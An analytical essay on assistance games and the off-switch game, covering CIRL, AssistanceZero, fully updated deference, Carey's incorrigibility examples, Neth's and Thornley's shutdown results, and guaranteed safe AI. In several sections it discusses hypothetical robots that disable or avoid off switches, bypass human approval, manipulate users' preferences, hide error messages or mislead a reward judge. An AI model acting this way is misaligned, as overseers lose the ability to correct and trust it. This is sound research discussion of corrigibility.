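Harriet is indifferent between the first two rows when $92(1-\theta) = 51$, which gives $\theta = 41/92 \approx 0.446$. By symmetry, she switches to two paperclips at $\theta = 51/92 \approx 0.554$. These thresholds appear in Russell's book as 44.6 and 55.4 cents.

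Robbie has no reason to change his strategy either. If Harriet makes two staples, $\theta$ lies between 0 and 0.446 and averages about 0.223, so he expects 90 staples to be worth about $70 to her and 50 of each item to be worth $50. If she makes one of each, $\theta$ averages 0.5, so he expects 50 of each to be worth $50 and 90 of either item only $45. Since neither player can do better by changing strategy alone, the pair of strategies is an equilibrium.

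Harriet teaches Robbie when $\theta$ is in the middle range. If $\theta = 0.45$, she would make two staples if she were working alone, because they are worth $1.10 and one of each is worth $1. But two staples would lead Robbie to make 90 more, for a total of $50.60, whereas one of each leads to a total of $51. She therefore gives up ten cents of her own output to stop Robbie from making too many staples. An ordinary inverse reinforcement learning program would infer from her choice that $\theta$ is exactly 0.5, though in this small game it would still make the right batch.

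Teaching adds little here. If Harriet always makes what she would make alone, the average total is $69, and the equilibrium raises it to about $69.27. Most of the benefit comes from Robbie watching her at all, since without any information he would make 50 of each and the average would be $51.50. The example proves that an incentive to teach exists, but it is little evidence of how large that incentive usually is.

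Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found a clearer effect in a simulation where a robot watched a demonstration on a grid and then collected reward by itself. An expert demonstrator went straight to the best spot and stayed there, which taught the robot little about the rest of the grid. A demonstrator that chose its path to teach the robot also visited other good areas. Across 500 randomly chosen reward functions, the robot did better after the teaching demonstrations. A program generated both kinds of demonstration, so the result doesn't show that people teach this way.

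Russell is also wrong to claim that the paperclip game has only one equilibrium, because Harriet and Robbie could use the opposite code. She would make two *staples* when she values paperclips highly, and Robbie would respond with 90 paperclips. If $\theta = 1$, they would end up with $90 instead of $92, but neither could gain by switching alone. Even though they share a goal, they can misunderstand each other if they follow different codes. If Harriet cared only for paperclips and used the opposite code while Robbie used the original one, she would make two staples, Robbie would add 90 more, and the whole pile would be worthless to her.

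### Learning a common code

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledged that their solution assumes someone could program both players in advance. In *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games*, Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026) let the players find a code by playing repeatedly. In each of $T$ rounds, the human sees her current preference $\theta^{(t)}$ and acts. The assistant sees the action but not the preference, responds, and then learns the round's reward.

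The researchers compare the players' total reward with what the best fixed pair of rules would have earned. One rule, $\pi_H$, assigns a human action to each preference, and the other, $\pi_A$, assigns a response to each human action. The shortfall, or regret, is

$$\alpha \max_{\pi_H, \pi_A} \sum_{t=1}^{T} r(\pi_H, \pi_A; \theta^{(t)}) - \sum_{t=1}^{T} r(\pi_H^{(t)}, \pi_A^{(t)}; \theta^{(t)}),$$

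where $\alpha$ is the fraction of the best possible total that the players aim for. The algorithms reach $\alpha = 1 - 1/e$, or about 63 per cent, with a shortfall that grows roughly as $T^{3/4}$. The average shortfall per round therefore shrinks as $T^{-1/4}$, and making it ten times smaller takes about 10,000 times as many rounds. If the players agree beforehand on how sequences of human actions correspond to the assistant's rules, it takes about 100 times as many.

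Ananthakrishnan and her co-authors also proved that no efficient algorithm can guarantee a higher fraction in every such game, unless a widely held conjecture about the limits of computation is false. The guarantee covers the worst case, so the players may do much better in a particular game. But it requires the human to follow an algorithm too, one that plans from the whole history of her preferences, and it requires the assistant to receive an accurate score after every round. Real users don't reliably plan this way or give accurate scores.

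### Comparison with learning from human feedback

Most developers of chatbots use people's judgements in a different way, through a reward model.

| Step | Learning from human feedback | Assistance game |
|---|---|---|
| The person's role | Judges the machine's outputs | Acts alongside the machine |
| Evidence about preferences | Comparisons from before the final training | Everything the person does during the task |
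| The machine's picture of the goal | One score for each answer | A probability for each possible goal |
| What the machine maximises | The reward model's score | The person's own reward, which the machine cannot see |
| End of learning about preferences | When the reward model is finished | Only when no uncertainty remains |

*AssistanceZero* (Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues, 2025) argues that assistance games avoid two faults of human feedback. One is that human feedback discourages clarifying questions. Suppose a user asks an assistant to tidy a folder, and there is a 60 per cent chance that she wants the duplicates deleted and a 40 per cent chance that she wants the files sorted. A correct job is worth 1, a wrong job is worth 0, and the nuisance of a question subtracts 0.1. Acting on the likelier guess is worth 0.6 on average and asking first is worth 0.9, so an assistant that solves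 the game asks. A rater who compares single replies, however, may well prefer a finished job to a question. Developers can instruct raters to reward good questions, but they have to anticipate the need, whereas in the game the value of asking follows from the uncertainty about what the user wants.

The other fault is that raters make mistakes, so a model can earn approval by fooling them. In an assistance game, the machine gains nothing by fooling the person, because its payoff depends on what she values, not on her opinion of the result.

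This advantage holds if the machine's objective really is her reward, which the framework assumes. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues wrote that misalignment in AI comes entirely from the robot not knowing what the human knows, and that people could program in the correct reward function if they had it. The problem of inner alignment casts doubt on this, because it can also arise when someone trains a neural network to play an assistance game. The game specifies what a good assistant would do, but not how to ensure that training produces one.

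### Building houses in Minecraft

For years, researchers had solved only very small assistance games, typically with about ten or fewer possible preferences and goals such as collecting lemons. Laidlaw and colleagues tried a much larger one in a version of the building game Minecraft. A person builds a house on a grid of 11 by 10 by 10 cells, and an assistant helps without seeing the plan. The game has more than $10^{400}$ possible houses and over 20,000 actions. Both players gain a point for each block correctly placed or removed and lose a point for each wrong one.

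PPO, a widely used reinforcement learning algorithm, failed at this. Early in training, most of its block placements were wrong and lost points, so it learned to build almost nothing. The researchers then developed AssistanceZero from AlphaZero, the program that mastered chess and Go by searching through possible moves. AlphaZero's search requires the rules and the score, but in an assistance game the score depends on the hidden goal, and what happens next depends on the person. AssistanceZero therefore trains a neural network to predict the type of block the person wants in each cell and her next action, and uses these predictions in its search.

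When helping a simulated builder with houses it had not seen in training, AssistanceZero placed 27 per cent of the structure, while the best version of PPO placed 7 per cent. The builder needed 158 actions instead of 200 and completed more of the house.

The researchers also tested the assistant on real people. Each participant built the same house five times, first for practice and then under four conditions in random order: alone, with AssistanceZero, with an expert human helper, and with an assistant that imitated such a helper. Participants rated helpfulness on a five-point scale, giving AssistanceZero an average of 3.1, the imitator 1.7 and the human expert 4.0. They also needed significantly fewer actions with AssistanceZero than alone. They were impressed by how it learned from corrections, such as when someone removed one or two wrong blocks and it removed the others of the same kind.

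The experiment shows that assistance games are no longer confined to toy problems, but it doesn't show that they work better than learning from human feedback. The imitator represented only the first stage of that process, in which a model copies human examples. Laidlaw and colleagues left out the stage in which people compare a model's actions because they thought people could hardly judge whether a single step to the left was better than a step up. The imitator also learned from very few sessions with a human helper. In Minecraft, a computer can count the wrong blocks exactly, so the researchers had a correct reward for training, which designers of assistants for everyday life lack.

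In Minecraft, as in the 2016 game, both players see the state of the world. *Observation Interference in Partially Observable Assistance Games* (2024) instead gives each player their own observations. The 2016 shortcut no longer applies, because the game is as hard as the general two-player problem. The assistant's actions can also affect what the person sees. For example, a coding assistant might hide an error message. If the person tends to overreact to harmless errors, hiding one could increase their shared reward, so a common goal doesn't guarantee openness.

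### People make mistakes

The third principle relies on a model of how preferences lead to behaviour, which cannot be inferred from behaviour alone. Someone who always picks the best option under a reward function $R$ acts exactly like someone who always picks the worst option under $-R$. Observers can tell them apart only by assuming something about how competent people are. One such assumption is the logistic formula behind reward models, under which people choose the worse of two answers more often when the answers are close in value.

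Russell acknowledges that the theorems in his book mostly assume a rational human. He compares this to an engineer's assumption that beams are rigid, but adds that people are probably much further from rational than beams are from rigid. Rohin Shah's review of the book illustrates the difficulty of inferring preferences from behavior. While writing it, Shah wasn't considering whether to become a fireman, so an observer shouldn't conclude that he had compared the two and preferred writing. People are nearly always partway through some larger plan, and most alternatives never occur to them.

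Laidlaw and colleagues measured how much the choice of human model matters. They recorded five people building houses over 18 sessions and compared eight models of their behaviour. The models that assumed nearly optimal play predicted people's actions very badly and finished about 80 per cent of a house in three minutes, while real people finished 25 per cent. A model that only imitated the recordings predicted well but built too slowly. The best compromise combined imitation with planning and finished 26 per cent in the same time.

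So a modest amount of data can correct the assumption of rationality. But the participants could see the finished house as a transparent blueprint, and the researchers also knew the goal, so the researchers could tell a mistake from a preference. In ordinary life, an observer isn't given the person's goal. When someone keeps putting off a medical appointment, the observer can't be sure whether she doesn't want to go or wants to and keeps failing.

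Shah responded that the model may not have to be completely right, because a machine that is unsure of its goal accepts correction and people can fix its mistakes as they appear. He did not find it obvious that this would be enough. Correction works best where mistakes are easy to see and do little harm, as with misplaced blocks.

### Preferences change

The 2016 definition keeps $\theta$ fixed throughout the game, but real preferences change, and the assistant itself may change them. In the paperclip game, suppose Harriet values both items equally, so the best she and Robbie can do is $51. If Robbie could persuade her that paperclips are worthless, two staples from her and 90 from him would be worth $92 by her new standards but only $46 by her old ones. A machine that measures satisfaction by whatever preferences people end up with therefore has an incentive to change them. Russell has the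 same worry about recommendation algorithms, and he regards it as a serious philosophical challenge to his own proposal.

Ananthakrishnan and colleagues allow a different $\theta$ in every round but require the whole sequence to be fixed before play begins. Their results cover someone whose wishes vary with the weather, but not someone whose tastes change in response to the assistant. They also prove fundamental limits on what an assistant can learn when preferences depend on earlier rounds.

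Another answer, which Shah mentions, is for the machine to learn people's preferences about how their preferences should change. Many people would be glad to start enjoying exercise, but would object to a machine that lowered their ambitions to make them easier to please. This approach rules out the crudest manipulation, though a machine could influence these second-order preferences too.

### People disagree

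One person and one robot can share a single reward function, but two people who want different things have different payoffs, so they may no longer have an incentive to teach the robot honestly. Suppose Robbie now works for Harriet, who values paperclips at 30 cents and staples at 70, and Ivan, who values them the other way round. Robbie asks both what a paperclip is worth and acts on the average. If both are truthful, the average is 50 cents and he makes 50 of each, which is worth $50 to each person. If Harriet claims that paperclips are worthless to her, the average falls to 35 cents and he makes 90 staples, which are worth $63 to her and $27 to Ivan.

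Giving everyone a separate assistant doesn't solve the problem. In an example from the book, Harriet is going to be late for a meeting with Ivan, so her assistant arranges for Ivan to be even later. Russell expects very capable machines to find loopholes in laws against such behaviour. A machine that cared equally about everyone might instead leave its owner to help people in Somalia who need it more, so nobody would buy it. Shah was less worried about loopholes because, if everyone has a capable assistant, people may be able to detect and punish antisocial behaviour much as they do now.

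The problem involves politics and moral philosophy as much as computer science. Russell's essay leaves several questions open, including what to do about people who want to harm others and whether anyone can compare the strength of different people's preferences. Learning from human feedback raises the same questions, although a developer who averages raters' judgements into one score answers them implicitly.

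### Preferences as the target

Some critics think that even perfect knowledge of preferences would be the wrong goal. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024), for example, argues for moving past preferences as the basis of alignment.

One difficulty is that a reward function gives every outcome a number, so it must rank any two outcomes as equal or put one above the other. People don't always rank outcomes this way. Someone may be unable to choose between a career in medicine and one in music. If she valued the two exactly equally, an extra $100 a year for the doctor would be enough to make her choose medicine. It probably wouldn't be, so no value of $\theta$ describes her correctly.

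Building an AI system to satisfy its user's wishes also raises a moral difficulty. A good doctor doesn't simply give patients whatever they would choose, and a good teacher doesn't give pupils the marks they want, because both roles have standards that other people help set. It might be better to hold the AI system to standards of this kind instead.

Russell could reply that he uses "preference" broadly enough to include people's moral views and their wish for honest doctors and fair marks. That answers part of the moral objection, but it makes preferences even harder to infer from behaviour. It doesn't help with the choice between medicine and music, because the mathematics still requires a number for each. A designer could let the machine leave such choices to the person, which would fit the spirit of Russell's proposal better than it would fit the formal definition.

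### Use in 2025 and 2026

Researchers are still developing the framework. Shallow Review's *Assistance games, assistive agents*, part of a catalogue of AI safety research, lists it as a separate research agenda and names Russell, Anca Dragan, David Krueger, Joar Skalse and Caspar Oesterheld among the people working on it. The agenda's outputs include AssistanceZero and work on training language-model agents to empower their users. Much of the central work has come from Berkeley, including the 2016 paper, AssistanceZero and the 2026 algorithms, all of which Russell co-authored.

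Companies don't usually use assistance games to make chatbots. In 2025, Laidlaw and colleagues described pretraining, imitation of human examples and learning from human feedback as the dominant way to train general assistants. They said assistance games had been studied little by comparison, which they attributed to the difficulty of planning under uncertainty and the need for an accurate model of the user.

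They also outlined how a developer might apply the framework to a language model. Messages would count as actions, and a written description of a task would serve as the hidden goal. One language model would play the user, and another would read the description at the end of the conversation and judge whether the assistant had completed the task. The assistant would not see the description, so it would have a reason to ask questions. Misleading the simulated user would not earn it a better score, but it could still gain by misleading the judge, whose verdict would be the reward in training. For programming, they suggested hidden tests instead, which would give the assistant a reason to look for bugs that the user hadn't noticed. Such tests are harder to fool, but they are also an objective that someone has to write, and they can leave out something the user cares about.

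## The off switch and the meaning of "provably beneficial"

A user who notices such an omission can still stop the machine, unless it prevents her. A machine that plans well and has a fixed objective has a reason to prevent her, since it can't finish its job once it is off. In *Human Compatible*, Russell called this "really the core of the problem of control for intelligent systems" and argued that a machine uncertain about what people want would not disable its off switch. His argument comes from a small assistance game that Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016) analysed in *The Off-Switch Game*. The game is also the simplest case of what he means by "provably beneficial" AI.

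### The game and its proof

Robbie is considering one action, such as booking a hotel room for Harriet. Let $U$ be what the action is worth to her, on a scale where switching Robbie off is worth 0. Harriet knows $U$, but Robbie has only a probability distribution over it. He moves first and has three choices:

- He acts at once, bypassing the off switch, and Harriet gets $U$.
- He switches himself off, and Harriet gets 0.
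- He tells Harriet his plan and waits. If she lets him go ahead, she gets $U$. If she switches him off, she gets 0.

Robbie's aim is to make Harriet's payoff as large as possible. Suppose she is rational, which here means that she lets him go ahead exactly when $U$ is at least 0. Waiting then gives her $\max(U,0)$. Whatever $U$ turns out to be, this is at least as large as $U$ and at least as large as 0, so the same must be true on average:

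$$\mathbb{E}[\max(U,0)] \;\geq\; \max(\mathbb{E}[U],\,0).$$

The left side is the value of waiting, and the right side is the best Robbie can do without consulting Harriet, so waiting is never worse.

Let $G = \mathbb{E}[\max(U,0)]$ be the expected benefit from actions Harriet would like and $L = \mathbb{E}[\max(-U,0)]$ the expected harm from actions she would dislike. Acting is worth $G - L$, switching off is worth $0$, and waiting is worth $G$, so waiting is better than the best of the other two options by the smaller of $G$ and $L$. This advantage is positive whenever Robbie thinks the action could turn out either way, even if he is fairly sure that Harriet will like it.

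The proof assumes that Harriet's decision depends on $U$. If a random event such as lightning determined whether Robbie went ahead, and he did so with probability $p$, waiting would be worth $p\,\mathbb{E}[U]$, which is never more than the value of the better option, acting or switching off. Robbie has a reason to keep the switch because he learns something about what Harriet wants from how she uses it.

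### The hotel booking

In the book's example, Robbie thinks the booking is equally likely to have any value to Harriet between −40 and 60. Booking at once is worth 10 on average. If he asks first, there is a 60 per cent chance that Harriet approves, and the bookings she approves are worth 30 on average, so asking is worth $0.6 \times 30 = 18$. These figures are correct. Asking is worth 8 more than booking at once because it avoids the 40 per cent of cases in which the booking would be worth −20 on average.

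Now suppose Harriet gives the wrong answer with probability $\varepsilon$, whatever the stakes. She misses some good bookings and approves some bad ones, so asking is worth

$$(1-\varepsilon) \times 18 - \varepsilon \times 8 = 18 - 26\varepsilon.$$

This is more than 10 as long as $\varepsilon$ is below $8/26$, or about 0.31, so Robbie is still better off asking even if Harriet gets nearly a third of her answers wrong.

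But how much error Robbie should tolerate depends on his beliefs. When acting looks better than switching off, he should ask only if $\varepsilon$ is below $L/(G+L)$. In *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed* (2025), the philosopher Sven Neth moves the range to between −10 and 90, so that Robbie is 90 per cent sure Harriet wants the room. Booking at once is then worth 40 on average, and asking a perfectly reliable Harriet is worth 40.5. An error rate of about 1.2 per cent is enough to make Robbie book without asking, even though Harriet's judgement is far better than in the first example.

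A constant error rate is a harsh assumption, since people seldom get important decisions wrong as often as trivial ones. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues assumed instead that Harriet lets Robbie go ahead with probability

$$\pi(U) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-U/\beta}},$$

where a larger $\beta$ means worse judgement. With $\beta = 10$ in the original hotel example, she refuses a booking worth 10 to her 27 per cent of the time, but one worth 40 less than 2 per cent of the time. She makes mistakes in about 14 per cent of cases overall, and asking is still worth about 16.5. The same number of mistakes spread evenly would reduce it to about 14.4.

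For a normal distribution with mean $\mu$ and variance $\sigma^2$, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved that the advantage of waiting is

$$\Delta = \sigma^2\,\mathbb{E}[\pi'(U)] - |\mu|\Pr(C).$$

Here $\pi'$ measures how strongly Harriet's decision responds to $U$, and $C$ is the event that she overrules Robbie's best guess. Robbie has more reason to wait when he is less certain and when Harriet's decisions respond more strongly to $U$. He has less reason to wait when he is confident in his best guess and she often overrules it. They gave the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool alone. The car knows what it should do and the toddler is a poor judge of its driving, so it would be irresponsible to offer her a big red off switch.

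In the simulations, Robbie produced the most value when his uncertainty matched the evidence he had, so designers can't solve the problem by making him as unsure as possible. Adding uncertainty strengthened his reason to wait but made him less useful, and the loss was greater when he had more actions to choose from. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) similarly describes a fine balance between a robot that is too sure of itself to accept correction and one that asks too often to be worth having.

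### When the machine is certain and wrong

Suppose Robbie believes that the booking is worth between 20 and 60 to Harriet, when its true value to her is −30. He sees no chance of harm, so $L = 0$ and he gains nothing by asking. If he thinks Harriet might sometimes answer wrongly, asking looks worse than booking at once. Her protests can't change his mind, because Bayes' rule multiplies the probability he gave each possibility beforehand, and he gave harm a probability of zero. He has to conclude that she made a mistake.

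*Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) builds a series of games around this kind of error. In one, a robot can take a safe route worth 1 or a risky route worth $2 - 52\theta$. $\theta$ is equally likely to be 0 or 1, so the risky route is worth either 2 or −50, and only the person knows which. In 10 per cent of cases a programmer has put a plus sign where the minus sign should be. The faulty robot calculates that the risky route is worth 2 or 54, so it takes that route whatever the person tells it. In 5 per cent of cases the robot is faulty and $\theta = 1$, which lowers the expected payoff by 2.5. Since no other outcome is worth more than 2, the person would be better off without the robot.

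Adding an off switch along the risky route doesn't change what the faulty robot does, because it assigns a value of 0 to switching off and at least 2 to continuing. Learning $\theta$ from the person doesn't help either, since the mistake is in the formula that turns $\theta$ into a reward.

Programming the robot to obey the switch helps. The person can order the safe route and shut down a robot that takes the risky one, for an expected payoff of 0.9. But if there is a way around the place where the switch works, the faulty robot takes it. Carey tried two remedies. A large reward for shutting down makes even a correctly programmed robot shut itself down. Compensating the robot for whatever it loses by shutting down makes it indifferent to being shut down once it reaches the switch, but it still avoids the switch if doing so brings a trivial benefit, such as spare parts.

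Carey judged these robots by the standard of Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015), who call an AI system corrigible if it cooperates with what its creators regard as a corrective intervention, despite the incentives to resist. He argued that an off switch should work even if the designers got the prior or the reward function wrong, because it is for emergencies in which other safeguards have failed. He recommended a small shutdown module that engineers could verify separately, in a machine with no incentive to remove or avoid it. He thought such a system could be described as an assistance game but did not construct one.

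Carey's games show that uncertainty protects people only from mistakes that the machine considers possible. They don't show how likely such a failure is, because the 10 per cent error rate and the loss of 50 are invented. More recent work suggests that the other half of his recommendation, a machine with no incentive to interfere with the switch, is also hard to achieve. In *The shutdown problem*, Thornley (2024) proved three theorems suggesting that agents which meet some innocuous-seeming conditions will often try to prevent or cause the pressing of a shutdown button, even when doing so leaves them worse off.

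### Fully updated deference

The off-switch game ends after one decision. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledged that in a longer game a robot might disable its switch, learn what the person wants in some other way, and then decide for itself.

In the hotel example, if Harriet gives the wrong answer 10 per cent of the time, asking her is worth $18 - 2.6 = 15.4$. If Robbie could learn exactly what the room is worth to her by watching her for a week, deciding for himself would be worth 18 minus the loss from the delay. He would disable the switch whenever that loss was less than 2.6.

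Rohin Shah made the same point in his review of *Human Compatible*. If a robot knows that some action is safe, such as doing nothing, it may disable the switch, take that action and observe people until it understands why they wanted to turn it off. Shah didn't think this was obviously bad, since a robot that does nothing until it can be useful would not be a catastrophe. He expected really bad outcomes only if the robot became confident in the wrong reward.

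Eliezer Yudkowsky, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, calls a more general version the problem of fully updated deference. An uncertain machine defers to people because it can learn from them. Once it has learned everything it can, it pursues a fixed objective, the average of the objectives it still considers possible, and has the usual reasons to resist shutdown. A machine that foresees this stage may also resist earlier so that it is still running then.

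The blogger Scott Alexander illustrates the objection in *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022) with an imaginary AI that sincerely tries to satisfy people's preferences and announces that it will fill the universe with paperclips in their favourite colour. It is uncertain about the colour and willing to learn more, but it has never considered that people might not want the paperclips.

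Shah replied that this is a problem only if the machine's beliefs are wrong. A machine that started with a reasonable prior and has learned all it can should already know that people like to be happy and don't like to be killed, so acting on its conclusions should turn out well. He thought Yudkowsky's and Carey's objections were worrying only if designers can't write even a reasonable prior, and he considered it a strong claim that they can't.

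This answers the objection that deference is bound to end badly, but it doesn't restore the off switch as a safeguard, because people want an off switch in case the prior is unreasonable and they haven't noticed.

### Giving every preference some probability

Russell answers in the book that the machine should never give zero probability to any possible preference. It could start with fairly simple hypotheses about what people want and add more complicated ones as the simple ones fail to explain how people behave. In the limit, it would fall back on something like the universal prior, which gives some probability to every hypothesis that a computer program can express and more to those with shorter programs.

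Even a small initial doubt can determine whether Harriet's refusals stop Robbie. Suppose he thinks there is a 99.9 per cent chance that the booking is worth 40 to her and a 0.1 per cent chance that it is worth −40. He also thinks she gives the wrong answer 1 per cent of the time, so a refusal is 99 times as likely if she dislikes the room as if she likes it. After one refusal, the probability that she dislikes it rises to about 9 per cent, and Robbie would still book. After a second, it rises to about 91 per cent, and he stops. If he had started with zero probability that she dislikes the room, no number of refusals would have stopped him.

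The example also shows the limits of this answer. By the rule above, Robbie would ask before booking only if Harriet's error rate were below 0.1 per cent, so she has to find out about the plan and object twice before he acts. Her two objections also have to be independent. If Robbie suspects that she has confused this hotel with another, he learns little from hearing the same answer again.

Shah thought Russell's approach could work in principle, but that the computation might not be feasible in practice and that it wasn't clear how to handle preferences that change over time. Russell wants more research on both problems. Shah added that deference could also fail if the machine has a good prior over preferences but misunderstands how people's behaviour reflects them. A broad prior wouldn't correct that mistake.

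### Misleading answers and machines that avoid information

Neth turned this into a general objection. People lie about their preferences, sometimes to themselves, so a machine with an accurate picture of human psychology will expect some misleading answers. Designers could try to make it ignore this possibility, but then it would do badly at tasks that require understanding people. A machine that is confident enough in its plan will not ask, however rare misleading answers are.

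A machine in this position may be willing to hear a human's opinion without being willing to obey it. If Harriet gives the wrong answer 2 per cent of the time in Neth's example, Robbie would book whatever she said, so hearing her opinion and then deciding for himself is worth 40, the same as booking at once. Waiting for her permission is worth slightly less, because he must then follow her answer even when it is wrong. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues had compared waiting to receiving free information, which by a known theorem never makes a decision worse on average. Neth showed that the comparison fails here because waiting also requires Robbie to obey.

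Robbie may be right to ignore an answer that is probably mistaken. *The Veto Variable* (2026) summarises a 2017 result by Smitha Milli and colleagues that when people aren't perfectly rational, a robot that acts on their underlying preferences can serve them better than one that follows their orders. Neth agreed that ignoring Harriet can be reasonable if Robbie's prior is reasonable. But the off-switch game was meant to spare designers from specifying people's preferences correctly, and specifying a good prior over those preferences may be just as hard.

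He also questioned whether machines will always value information. The theorem assumes that the machine maximises expected utility and is certain that it will update its beliefs correctly. Someone might want a more cautious machine that gives extra weight to the worst case, but such a machine sometimes prefers not to learn something that could mislead it. Exact updating also takes too much computation for large problems, and a machine that knows it only approximates the right answer may sometimes have reason to refuse free information.

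No one knows how often a real machine would resist shutdown for these reasons, and Neth's examples don't provide an estimate. He argued that one failure could be enough to cause serious harm if the action were irreversible. His example, taken from *Human Compatible*, was a machine carrying out a plan against climate change that turned the sky permanently orange.

### When the machine knows something the person doesn't

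The original game also assumes that Harriet knows everything relevant to her decision. Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2024), in *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, dropped this assumption. Russell was one of the six researchers. In their main example, a person wants to delete some files and knows whether her computer runs version 1.0 or 2.0 of its operating system. Her assistant doesn't know the version, but it can see whether a piece of code works on the old version or the new one. All four combinations are equally likely. Running the code has these payoffs, and not running it is worth 0:

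| Operating system | Code for the old version | Code for the new version |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 3 | −5 |
| 2.0 | −1 | 5 |

If the assistant always asks, the person has to decide without knowing which code it has. She does best by refusing on version 1.0 and agreeing on version 2.0, which gives an average payoff of $(-1+5)/4 = 1$. They do better if the assistant runs old code without asking and asks only about new code, which raises the average to $(3-1+5)/4 = 1.75$. The assistant then bypasses the off switch half the time, even though the person is perfectly rational and both want the same thing.

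This does no harm, because the person is better off on average. But someone watching the assistant run code without permission can't easily tell whether it has useful information or a bad prior.

Garber and colleagues proved that the assistant can always defer if the person already knows everything it knows. They also found cases in which giving the person more information makes the assistant defer less. Allowing a limited amount of communication can have the same effect. More information never lowers the best payoff the two can achieve together, so in these cases greater benefit comes with less control for the person. Like the original game, theirs has a single decision and no penalty for asking.

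*Human Control* (2023) lists conditions under which a machine playing an assistance game will shut down when it should. The machine's observations must reveal the person's private information, and it must know everything the person has observed. It must also be able to shut itself down, and the person must never ask for an unnecessary shutdown. These conditions are sufficient, so a machine that violates one might still shut down when it should. However, a machine that understood the person well enough to meet them would have the least need of an off switch.

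### What the proof covers

Russell described his method in slides that the Future of Life Institute (2017) published. Researchers define a formal problem, assume that the robot solves it arbitrarily well, and try to prove that the person is better off with the robot. They then gradually make the problem more realistic. "Provably beneficial" therefore describes a machine in a model. Russell's slides for a talk at TU Wien end the off-switch argument with "Theorem: Robot is provably beneficial".

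The theorem for the off-switch game assumes that the person knows the action's value to her, $U$, and decides accordingly. A robot that maximises her expected payoff, and thinks the action could be either good or bad for her, then waits for her decision. She receives $\max(U,0)$, which is never less than she would get without the robot. Once the robot waits, this holds for every value of $U$, whatever the robot's exact probabilities. If her judgement is at all imperfect, those probabilities matter because they determine whether the robot waits.

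The theorem does not prove that a particular machine maximises anyone's payoff. Engineers would have to show that separately, and for a trained neural network they would face the problem of inner alignment. Shutdown tests on today's language models show what their training produced. The results neither confirm nor refute the theorem, because these models were not designed as players of the off-switch game.

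Russell has sometimes stated the result more broadly than the proof allows. The opening chapter of the 2020 edition of his textbook with Norvig says that a machine has a positive incentive to let itself be switched off if and only if it is uncertain about the human objective. This is false in general, because a large reward for shutting down, like the one Carey tried, gives a robot such an incentive even if it is certain about the objective. It does hold for the incentive a later chapter calculates for a robot booking a hotel room. According to the Oxford Institute for Ethics in AI's *Write-up of the Ethics in AI Colloquium*, Russell has also made a more careful claim, that the game shows guarantees can be derived that "might someday underpin" provably beneficial AI.

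Neth thinks this programme faces a dilemma. Assumptions about the machine and the person that are strong enough to prove interesting theorems may not hold for real systems, while weaker ones that hold more widely prove little. He allows that some assumptions in between might be both realistic and strong enough, though nobody has found them. Theoretical work since 2017 supports his caution, because each more realistic model has made deference depend on a further condition. Russell's method should produce such results if it is working, since researchers learn which assumptions matter by removing them. The theorem is still a good reason to build uncertainty into machines, but it doesn't justify doing without other safeguards.

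### Guaranteed safe AI

Russell has since supported a different way of using proofs. He co-authored the position paper *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024), which proposes AI systems with quantitative safety guarantees. Such a system has three components. The world model describes mathematically how the AI affects the outside world. The safety specification defines which effects are acceptable. The verifier produces a checkable proof that the AI meets the specification according to the world model.

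Suppose, for example, that an insulin pump treats a patient whose blood glucose is 10 millimoles per litre, and each unit of insulin lowers it by between 1.5 and 3. That range is the world model. The specification is that glucose must not fall below 4. In the worst case, a dose of $d$ units lowers glucose to $10 - 3d$, so the verifier approves any dose of up to 2 units. The verifier doesn't need probabilities for the values within the range, because the proof covers all of them.

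The off-switch game relies on the machine having the right kind of objective. In the pump, a neural network could suggest the dose without anyone needing to know what objective it had acquired in training, as long as the verifier checked every dose before delivery. This avoids part of the inner alignment problem and is close to what Carey wanted from his shutdown module, where the proof covers a small component and the rest of the system may contain errors.

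The guarantee still depends on the accuracy of the world model. If the patient has been exercising and each unit lowers her glucose by 4, the approved dose of 2 units takes it down to a dangerous level of 2, even though the proof contains no mistake. Doctors can measure how patients respond to insulin and widen the range to be safe. Neth's dilemma returns when the model has to cover everything a general-purpose assistant might affect. A narrow model may leave out what goes wrong, but with a model wide enough to include it, the verifier may be unable to approve any useful action. Nobody has equations for how a persuasive message changes a voter's opinions. Whoever writes a specification against harming people also has to define harm, which raises King Midas's problem again.

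## Christian's alignment problem, from biased software to superintelligence

Brian Christian opens *The Alignment Problem* with the kind of software that courts and hospitals have used for years, whose designers had to turn a contested idea such as fairness into a formula. He argues that fairness research, which studies bias, accountability and transparency in machine learning systems already in use, belongs to the same project as research on long-term safety. He told 80,000 Hours that people want their machine learning systems to do what they intend, whether the system is a parole formula with six parameters or a language model with a hundred billion.

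Christian had this hunch when he started the book in 2016, and he tried it out on the people he interviewed. He recalls that about half agreed and half disagreed. His hundred or so interviewees were not a cross-section of the field, since he had little interest in talking to people who thought advanced AI was a century away. Dario Amodei, who later co-founded the AI company Anthropic, told him early on that the two sets of problems were closely related even at a technical level. By 2021 Christian thought that more people had moved towards his view than away from it.

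### Stories instead of debate

Christian wanted to avoid a debate, so he told a series of stories instead of arguing for the thesis step by step, and left readers to reach the conclusion themselves. He called this persuading people "by osmosis". He used the present harms in "Prophecy" as an "on-ramp" to the trial-and-error learners in "Agency" and the machines in "Normativity" that have to learn what people value.

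The book moves from biased software to superintelligence in small steps, so by the end a superintelligent machine looks like a larger case of a fault the reader already knows. Christian wanted readers to see that "that sort of thing but worse" was on its way. But stories can only show that a failure happens and how, not how common it is or whether a more capable machine would fail in the same way. That depends on what the cases have in common, and one case from each part of the book is enough to test it.

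### COMPAS and two kinds of fairness

In 2016 Julia Angwin and her colleagues at the news organisation ProPublica investigated COMPAS, a program courts used to predict reoffending. They reported that among defendants who did not reoffend, COMPAS had rated Black people high risk much more often than white people. The program's maker replied that a high score meant the same for both groups, because about the same share of high-scoring defendants in each group went on to reoffend. Christian gives the critics' case first and the case for COMPAS some pages later. He then describes a mathematical result showing that both sides can be right.

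Four quantities describe how such a program treats a group:

- The base rate $p$ is the share of the group who reoffend.
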